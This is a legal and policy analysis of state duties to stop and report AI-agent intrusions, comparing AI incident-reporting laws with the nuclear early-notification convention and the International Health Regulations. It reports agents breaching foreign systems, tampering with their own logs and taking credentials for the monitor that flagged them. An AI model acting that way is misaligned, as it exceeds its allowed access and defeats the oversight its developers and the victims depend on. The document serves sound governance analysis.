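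The older duties also leave gaps, and an ongoing AI incident can fall into several of them at once. If an agent copies a foreign company's customer files, it may not infringe any right of the company's home state, and the damage is not physical. Human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and it is disputed how far that extends to people abroad. The law of armed conflict mostly does not apply in peacetime. The claim that the older duties cover most cases depends on reading each of them broadly.

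Customary international law doesn't form by majority vote, and the practice of the states most closely involved in an activity carries particular weight. So although Coco and de Souza Dias say that the statements in favour "overshadow" the four against, it is hard to be confident about a rule for AI developers that the country with the leading developers has declined to recognise.

There is less disagreement, though, about an incident that is still going on. Much of the resistance is to a duty to prevent future attacks, which might require states to monitor their networks constantly. The Tallinn experts also rejected a preventive duty, and limited the obligation to operations that are under way or imminent. The case for a binding duty is therefore strongest when a government knows that a system on its territory is seriously disrupting another state's government or essential services, and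 could stop it. Few governments would want to argue in public that they were free to let it continue. The duty is much less certain when the victim is a private company or the agent has only read some files.

### What a laboratory's government must know

Suppose an AI laboratory's agent is inside a foreign ministry's network. The laboratory may know, but neither its knowledge nor its acts count as its government's. The simplest way for the laboratory's government to find out is for the ministry's government to tell it. A message with the times, the network addresses and the laboratory's name would be enough. After that, the laboratory's government can't just reply that it knows nothing about the matter. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court said that a state in this position may have to explain how it has used its means of inquiry.

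If nobody has told the government, the victim must show that the government should have known. Coco and Dias make this fairly easy. They argue that AI systems are well documented to be at risk of failing in situations they were not trained for, so a state may be taken to know about the harm that results when companies on its territory use them in such situations. Their example is a company that uses facial recognition software abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise.

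This goes too far for agents. They meet unfamiliar situations all day, so every government with an AI laboratory would have constructive knowledge of every break-in. Albania was liable because its lookouts must have seen somebody laying those particular mines, not because mines are dangerous in general. General knowledge that agents sometimes break into systems is a reason to regulate laboratories, and each incident in 2026 has strengthened that reason. But a government is obliged to stop a particular agent only if it has some sign of trouble from that agent, or at least from the same laboratory's agents.

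Albania lost partly because it watched its coast carefully, whereas if a government does not monitor its laboratories, a victim has very little evidence from which to infer what it knew. Coco and de Souza Dias think *Corfu Channel* obliges states to have the basic means of finding out about harmful acts, but not to go looking for them. The Commission goes further and says a state must take steps to identify dangerous activities, and keep doing so, but that helps only if its articles cover software.

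### Is ordering a shutdown a reasonable step?

The Commission expects states to set and enforce rules for private plants, not to run the plants themselves. If an operator breaks the terms of its permit, the state must take appropriate action, "including where necessary terminating the authorization". The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state must take. Where the damage could be serious or irreversible, the state may have to act before the science is certain.

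The older cases favour measures short of closure. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal let the smelter keep running, and cited a Swiss dispute about a shooting range in one canton that endangered people in the neighbouring canton. The Swiss court first banned the shooting, then allowed it again after improvements, and said that demanding the removal of every danger went too far.

If the system is an AI agent, the sensible first step is for the government to tell the laboratory to stop the run, cancel the agent's access keys and keep its logs. This places little burden on the laboratory, and a government that knew of a serious intrusion would find it hard to defend a refusal. Withdrawing a whole model is harder to justify because it also cuts off people who are using it harmlessly, many of them in other countries and some perhaps in the state under attack. Withdrawal would be reasonable if the laboratory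 could not find the faulty agents or keep them from starting again, or if the harm was too grave to wait and see whether it could.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States has shown that a source state can get a model withdrawn within a day. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

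The order rested on export control law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it inform a particular person that specific exports need a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that new rules normally require, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. Under the same regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.

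The order was issued quickly, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that none had needed to (S&P Global, 2026). In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department would use the Act's consultation and interagency process if it meant to apply such controls generally. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because the order covered merely using a model as well as transferring technology.

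The department eased the order in stages. In late June it let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It ended the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that in return Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

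This shows that the United States, at least, is able to act, but it is much weaker evidence of a duty to do so. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Anthropic said that the government was worried about ways to get round the models' safeguards. Neither concern was about harm that the models were already causing in another country. The order therefore isn't evidence that the United States believes the law requires it to stop such harm.

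The legal basis might also fail in a live incident. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and they do not obviously cover what an American company's own agent does to a foreign server. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so OpenAI could have obeyed a ban on foreign users while its American staff kept the agent running. To stop such an agent, the government would need a different power, such as a law that lets it order a developer to suspend a system that is causing serious harm at home or abroad. Under the *Alabama* tribunal's ruling, a state that lacks the necessary power should change its laws.

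### The Medicare breach

The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, California time, six days after the order to Anthropic, which was still in force. The American government was therefore able to make a laboratory stop something at that time. It is less clear whether the government had to, and a claim by Australia would face difficulties from the start.

The known harm was slight. Australia had to close the portal and investigate, which is more than "detectable" but perhaps not "significant". None of this harm was physical in the Commission's sense, and it was well short of the serious consequences the Tallinn experts require. Australia's better argument would be that an intrusion into a government server infringes its sovereignty however little damage it does. That argument relies on the disputed duty to respect sovereignty, and many lawyers do not regard spying on another government's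 data as unlawful in itself.

The United States is clearly a source state, because OpenAI is an American company under American jurisdiction, wherever the servers were. If they were in another country, that country would be a source state as well.

Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. In June not even OpenAI knew about the breach, and no American official was monitoring its test runs. The argument that the United States had knowledge is stronger after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Officials could then have asked what else those agents had been doing. OpenAI could have answered by 12 August, so a government that had demanded a list of foreign victims could have told Canberra up to four weeks before the company's email. But on Coco and de Souza Dias's reading, *Corfu Channel* does not require a state to seek out such information, so failing to ask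 would more clearly be poor judgment than a breach of law.

By August there was probably no running agent to shut down, but reasonable steps still included telling Australia about the open flaw. Coco and de Souza Dias think that reporting and sharing information will often be all that *Corfu Channel* requires, and here a short message would have been enough. The American government was able to send one but lacked the information it needed to do so.

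The outcome might have been different if Services Australia had caught the agent at five in the morning and the Australian government had alerted Washington. American officials would have known about the intrusion and could probably have stopped the agent by calling OpenAI. They could still have argued that reading health-spending statistics was too trivial to trigger any duty, but not if the agent had been deleting patient records.

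## Who must report the incident, to whom and how fast?

A company whose AI agent breaks into a foreign system may have to report the break-in to a regulator under domestic or EU law, usually by a deadline. A government that learns of a danger to another country may have to warn that country under international law, though no treaty sets out this duty for AI. The two duties are separate, so a company can meet all its reporting requirements without the victim's government being told.

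A government can't pass on information it has never received. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that their agents have broken out. So in August 2026, when OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and Australia did not, nothing clearly required the company to tell the US government either.

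### What developers must report

In the United States, the reporting rules for advanced AI are state laws: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with the American laws and notes that the code sets fixed deadlines, which Article 55 does not.

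| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | In force |
| EU code of practice | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Voluntary |
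| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Authority of the member state where the incident happened, or the AI Office for some developers | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in 24-hour cases | In force |
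| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An Illinois state agency | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

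All three American laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that the definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

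As of December 2026, Article 55 and SB 53 are the only two of these laws that a developer can break. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts Article 73 as binding and in force, which is formally correct, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the obligations for those systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

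The AI Act applies to developers that put their models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. A company that fails to report a serious incident risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Schwab and colleagues doubt that Article 55 is enforceable in practice, because it sets no reporting period and so there is no point at which a company breaches it. This overstates the problem a little, since a regulator could reasonably treat a month's silence as undue delay. But a developer could argue that a week or two is not undue delay, even though a week is a long time during a live incident.

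All the deadlines start when the company finds out about the harm, so none would have helped before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline from that date would have expired on 15 August, the code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's fifteen-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the breach had met the definition, any of these deadlines would have required a report at least two weeks sooner.

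Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the EU legally requires developers to report serious AI incidents. Australia has only non-binding guidance. Some countries rely on older reporting channels. India's national cyber response team, for instance, expects notice within six hours of certain events, including AI-assisted attacks. Officials can monitor channels they already know, but the older rules may not cover an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

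China matters more because it has its own frontier developers. Zhang and colleagues describe official guidelines from September 2025 that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Under these guidelines, providers should prepare for emergencies and respond quickly. The guidelines are not binding and cover China's own response rather than warnings to other countries.

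### Where the reports go

None of the six sets of rules names a foreign government as a recipient of reports. SB 53's 24-hour rule comes closest, because it requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. If the people in danger were in Kenya, someone could argue that the Kenyan police were the appropriate authority, though California's legislators probably had American agencies in mind. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention sharing them with foreign governments.

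Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. A government that wanted to use this provision in an emergency would need the agreement in place beforehand. Neither Article 55 nor the definition of a serious incident says that the harm has to happen in Europe, so EU authorities could learn of an incident in Australia before the Australian government does, and Article 78(5) would not require them to pass the news on.

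EU law requires more between member states. Under Article 73, the authority that receives a report must notify the Commission immediately. But the amending regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk, the developer reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the member state where the developer or its legal representative is situated. If a Californian company has its representative in Ireland and its system harms patients in Portugal, the Office must tell Ireland. It would probably tell Portugal too, but this rule does not require it to.

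The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, comes closer to a duty to warn. It requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. When an incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities that receive the report must, where appropriate, inform the other affected states without undue delay. The directive applies whether or not AI was involved. However, it relies on the victim to report the incident, so it does not help an organisation that has not noticed the intruder, and the duty to inform other states does not extend to states outside the EU.

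### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face attack

Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena's reading of the law suggests this was because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the category about deception could have applied.

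They wrote in July, before it was publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later investigations showed that the agents had tried to tamper with their own logs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. The case that they used deception against their developer is therefore stronger than it looked in July. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception probably does not cover OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure hacking skill.

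The remaining requirement is a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to meet. They argue that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential consequences of what it does, and that an attack with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. However, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on another company, and their developer took twelve days to realise that the agents were its own. A regulator could fairly have called that evidence of increased risk. This uncertainty is a fault in the law, because reports are supposed to help governments find out what happened, but a developer has to finish much of its investigation before it can tell whether it must report.

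Lawyers also disagree about the European definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta say that it arguably does not cover the attack, which caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, so nobody had to settle the question.

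The next case could escape the EU's reporting rules in at least two ways. First, an agent might quietly copy confidential files from a company that is not critical infrastructure, which could be very damaging without meeting any part of the definition. Second, the model might never have been on the market. Constantin notes that the rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's duty to report may have depended on whether the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the EU market at the time. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the company would have had a good argument that it did not have to report to the EU. This gap is serious because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, developers' internal models are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

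Another gap is near misses, which Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. GovAI recommends adding such a duty and extending reporting to incidents during training, testing and internal use. In late May, before the main attack, OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. A duty to report near misses could have given a regulator more than a month's notice of the problem.

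### The AI Office's inquiry

On 7 September, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the German website that OpenAI's agents had taken over in May. A spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. In October, news emerged that the AI Office was also inquiring into the Hugging Face attack and a case in which one of Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the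 use of their models.

By early December the Commission had not formally opened an investigation into either company, although several headlines used that word. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

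Its main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Another possible argument is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. The developer would reply that the phrase means a trial deliberately run outside the laboratory, which is the more natural reading.

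An inquiry that starts three months after an attack cannot help to stop it. The power to demand information could be more useful during an incident, because refusing a request or giving misleading answers is itself an offence for which the Commission can fine the company. A regulator that had heard about one intrusion could ask the developer to list every other system its agents had entered, and then warn the countries where those systems are located.

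### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

States already have a treaty on who must warn whom when a private or public operator loses control of a dangerous technology. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactive contamination, and the managers sent workers away because they suspected a leak from their own reactor. Moscow publicly acknowledged the accident that evening, more than two days after the explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on exchanging information about such releases the year before.

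Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants, waste facilities and certain other sites, whether a state or a company under its jurisdiction runs them. The duty to notify begins when a release of radioactive material occurs or is likely to occur, and has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety, even if nobody has been hurt. The three American AI laws, by contrast, require a report only when harm has already happened or a very specific kind of deception has occurred.

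Under the convention, the state must "forthwith" tell the countries that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, that an accident has happened, what kind it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send any information it has that would help them limit the consequences. This includes the known or assumed cause, the likely course of the accident, the nature and quantity of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures under way. The state sends updates as the situation changes. For an AI intrusion, the equivalent information would be the flaw that the agent used, the addresses it worked from, the credentials it copied and whether anyone has stopped it.

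The convention makes each country responsible for warnings about private plants, which also gives governments a reason to make operators report to them quickly. The AI laws cover only reports from operators to government. A developer in California may have to inform the state government, but the state has no duty to inform the US federal government, which has no treaty duty to inform Australia.

Even a clear duty to report does not guarantee a warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no government had announced. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its facilities had released it. An AI agent releases no material that such stations could detect, so a government that said nothing about one would be less likely to be found out.

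### Is there a general duty to warn?

The 1986 convention applies only to nuclear accidents. Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 prevention articles would extend the duty to notify to hazardous activities in general. In an emergency, the state of origin must notify the state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and give it all the relevant information available. Unlike most of the articles, Article 17 was written for an incident in progress. Like the others, though, it is not a treaty rule, and it probably leaves out most of what an AI agent does, because the harm has to be physical in origin.

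An argument for a wider customary duty to warn would start with *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's breach was its failure to warn of mines. The judges relied on general principles rather than a treaty about mines, including "elementary considerations of humanity", which are not obviously limited to the sea. States have since written duties to warn into many treaties. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires immediate notice to states likely to suffer pollution damage, and the 1997 UN convention on shared rivers has a similar rule for emergencies. Giving a warning also takes little effort. If due diligence means taking reasonable steps, it is hard to see how a government could know of a serious danger to another country and reasonably not mention it.

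The opposing argument is that states would not keep writing such treaties if customary law already required them to warn each other. No state brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union for its silence over Chernobyl, even though the fallout led governments in much of Europe to restrict food. Even the 1986 convention lets governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In cyber security, governments often keep dangers secret on purpose. The United States has an official procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it for intelligence and other government uses. A country that openly reserves the right to keep such secrets is unlikely to believe it must warn everyone exposed.

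This practice is good evidence against a duty to disclose every known weakness. It is weaker evidence against a duty to warn of an attack in progress, because a hidden flaw may never cause harm, whereas Albania knew of mines in a channel that ships were about to enter. The most defensible view is that a government must warn another state when it knows that a particular system is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm to that state's people or essential services. Below that threshold, a warning is probably good practice but not a legal duty. The Medicare breach was well below it, so the American government would probably have had no duty to warn even if it had known.

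### Reasons to delay a report

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. Latham & Watkins warn of civil claims from affected users on top of fines, and Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, according to Fischer and Presta, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

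Under EU rules, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is useful but limited, because a claimant can still use the facts in a report. Schwab and colleagues note that India plans to go further, with a national AI incident database in which reporting carries no threat of penalty. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. The risk is that a company could gain immunity for carelessness just by reporting quickly. A sensible safe harbour would reduce the penalty for what the developer reports promptly and leave the victim's right to compensation intact.

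Governments also worry about reporting, because a warning proves that they knew about the danger. But a government that stays silent still has that knowledge, and if its records come out later, it could be held responsible for failing to warn, as Albania was in the Corfu Channel case. A warning is also some of the best evidence a government could have that it took reasonable steps.

A report may also expose a flaw before anyone has repaired it. This is a strong reason not to publish the details, but a weak one for withholding them from the people who run the vulnerable system, since they usually have to repair it. If thousands of organisations use the flawed software, though, a warning to all of them will probably leak. The developer should then tell the software's maker first and give the other organisations enough information to protect themselves, such as a setting to change or a service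 to switch off, without explaining how the attack works.

Reports made in the first days of an incident will also sometimes be wrong. A developer may misidentify the agent or overstate what it did, and a small national response team could waste a weekend on the mistake. Too many false alarms would lead officials to ignore later reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report once the incident is over or officials ask for one, at least where quick reporting would interfere with repairs. They think reports of many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, can wait longer. That may be true of reports to a regulator, who mainly wants to learn from what happened, but the victim needs a warning sooner because they may still have an open flaw or a stolen password to deal with.

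## What do the International Health Regulations show about warnings and border measures?

Governments have warned each other about disease outbreaks for well over a century. The current rules, the International Health Regulations, bind 197 states. They set out when a government must report an outbreak, how the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, checks the report, and how far other countries may restrict travel and trade in response. Membership is almost universal partly because, once WHO's member states adopt a text, it binds every member that does not object by a deadline.

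An AI incident would fall under the Regulations only through its effects on health. If an AI agent tampered with a city's water treatment and made people ill, the country where they fell ill might have to report the illness, but the source state would not have to report the agent.

The current version of the Regulations dates from 2005. The previous version, by the time it was replaced, required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty to report SARS, a severe respiratory disease new to science, when it broke out in the south of the country in late 2002, and it officially informed WHO only in February 2003. SARS killed almost 800 people. States were already rewriting the Regulations, and according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*, a study of Sierra Leone's preparations, SARS and other outbreaks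 sped up the work and led states to widen the range of events they must report.

### From a clinic to a declared emergency

Every state must have a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. National officials must be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. They use the flowchart printed in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new type of human influenza. For other events that might concern other countries, including illnesses of unknown cause, officials answer four questions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO.

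| Question | Examples of grounds for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases for the place and time, potential for a high impact, or a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, or illness more severe than expected |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events abroad, or a patient who has recently travelled |
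| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past, or inquiries from foreign officials or media |

Most of these questions are about what might happen. Officials can call an event serious when very few people have fallen ill yet, or just because they need help investigating it. Oddly, the last question gives a government a stronger duty to tell other countries about an event if it expects them to close their borders to its people.

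A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2016), an expert review of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, found that the assessment can take days if a country has few laboratories or its focal point has little authority. After notifying WHO, the government must keep sending information such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. Officials who know too little to answer the four questions should still consult WHO.

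A government can delay an international warning about an outbreak but cannot veto it. WHO can take up reports from doctors, aid organisations or the press without waiting for the government to notify it, but must first ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to reply and share whatever information is available. Other states that find an imported case should also tell WHO within 24 hours if they can. WHO usually keeps a government's own notification confidential at first. But if the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows.

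WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and the government of the country where the event is happening, but makes the final decision even if that government disagrees. WHO then issues temporary recommendations, such as screening departing passengers. These are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO extends them.

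### Going further than WHO advises

Article 43 allows a state to take stricter measures than WHO recommends, on certain conditions. The state must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence or, if there is too little evidence, on other available information, including from WHO. The measures must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the "appropriate level of health protection". So a state may act before the science is settled, but it should not close a border if testing passengers would protect its people well enough. The word "appropriate" weakens this limit, because a government that wants almost no risk can argue that only a ban gives enough protection.

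A state has further duties if its measure significantly interferes with international traffic, which generally means refusing people or goods entry or exit, or delaying them, for more than 24 hours. It must tell WHO within 48 hours what it has done and why, unless WHO had recommended the measure. WHO passes the reasons on to other states and may ask the state to reconsider. The state must review the measure within three months, and any state the measure affects can ask for consultations. But there is no penalty for ignoring any of this, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both states have agreed to it.

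### Little promise of help

Under Article 44, states undertake to collaborate "to the extent possible" in detecting and responding to outbreaks, giving each other technical and logistical support, and raising money, particularly for developing countries. WHO's duty to assist a state that asks for help carries the same qualification. A government facing an outbreak is therefore not entitled to any specific laboratory, medical team or sum of money from another state.

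This is a serious weakness, because the Regulations also require every state to build an expensive system for detecting outbreaks. WHO's review cites an estimate by Katz and colleagues that, for a typical South-East Asian country of 60 million people, the system would cost about $79 million to set up and between $151 million and $204 million a year to run. Only 42 of 196 states reported that they had the required capacities by the first deadline in 2012. By the extended deadline in 2014, 64 had done so, but Sierra Leone, where Ebola arrived that year, was not among them.

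### Ebola, 2014

The first known patient in the West African outbreak, a two-year-old boy in a Guinean village, fell ill on 28 December 2013. A local health post reported five deaths to district officials on 24 January, but the medical team that investigated suspected cholera. WHO's office in Guinea logged an unexplained disease on 13 March. Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on 22 March, and Guinea alerted WHO the same day, easily meeting the 24-hour deadline. By then, 84 days had passed since the boy fell ill, and officials knew of 49 cases and 29 deaths. Australia waited almost exactly as long to hear about the Medicare breach, and in both cases most of the delay came before anybody knew there was something to report.

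WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after Guinea's alert, and advised against any general ban on travel or trade. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched official, travel and news websites in March and April 2015 and wrote to embassies when the results were unclear. They found usable information on 187 states, of which 58 (31%) had exceeded or disregarded WHO's advice. Of these 58, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as compulsory quarantine. Eight of the 58 demanded a medical certificate, which was little use because symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus until the third day of symptoms.

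Article 43 allows governments to exceed WHO's advice, so doing so is not in itself a breach. The failure of most governments to explain their measures is better evidence of law-breaking. WHO collected 570 reports or rumours of travel measures in 69 countries and judged that 41 of the measures interfered with travel. When it asked governments about measures that seemed excessive, only 40% replied. Some told WHO that suspending flights or visas was not a "health measure", so the Regulations did not apply. Tejpar and Hoffman argue in *Canada’s Violation of International Law during the 2014–16 Ebola Outbreak* that Canada's visa restrictions failed to meet the conditions in Article 43 and were therefore unlawful.

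The restrictions also hindered the response. WHO's expert committee on the outbreak said they made it harder to recruit foreign health workers and bring them home. Nine airlines temporarily stopped flying to the affected countries. Some governments refused to let aircraft land to refuel even when nobody on board had been exposed to Ebola, which made it very difficult to evacuate people with malaria or appendicitis.

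### Omicron, 2021

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, according to WHO (2021) travel advice. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron and classed it as a "variant of concern". *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* records that at least 23 countries restricted travel that day. By 28 November, WHO had counted 56 countries with travel restrictions, according to 24 News HD's *WHO delivers Omicron warning asking unvaccinated people to cancel travel*.

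Omicron was already far more widespread than governments knew. The same study of genomic data found that samples collected by 26 November in 38 countries on five continents contained the variant, but public databases then held sequences from only three countries. Most of the others either did not know they had the variant or had not yet published their data, so other governments had no reason to ban their travellers.

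South Africa's foreign ministry described the travel bans as "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in genetic sequencing, in *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (DIRCO, 2021). It noted that the reaction was very different towards countries that had found new variants with no recent link to southern Africa. The African Union called for an end to the bans and complained that the region's scientists had limited access to the chemicals they needed to track Omicron. In January 2022 WHO recommended that states lift or ease their bans because they had failed to limit Omicron's international spread, according to Daily Sabah's *COVID-19 pandemic remains an extraordinary event*.

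Travel bans sometimes work. A modelling study, *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions*, estimates that Canada's restrictions on regions where new variants first appeared may have prevented about 971,000 diagnosed cases and 561 deaths. Most of the benefit came from suspending flights from India to slow the earlier Delta variant. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 321,000 to just over a million cases, and it assumes that the infections Canada kept out would have spread much like those that got in.

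Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022) accept in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* that a travel restriction can be lawful if it follows the evidence and no feasible alternative is less restrictive. By that test, a country could defend pausing travel for a few days while scientists worked out how dangerous Omicron was. A ban that covered several southern African countries for weeks, while travellers kept arriving from other places with confirmed cases, is much harder to defend.

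### Why an early report can be a bad bargain

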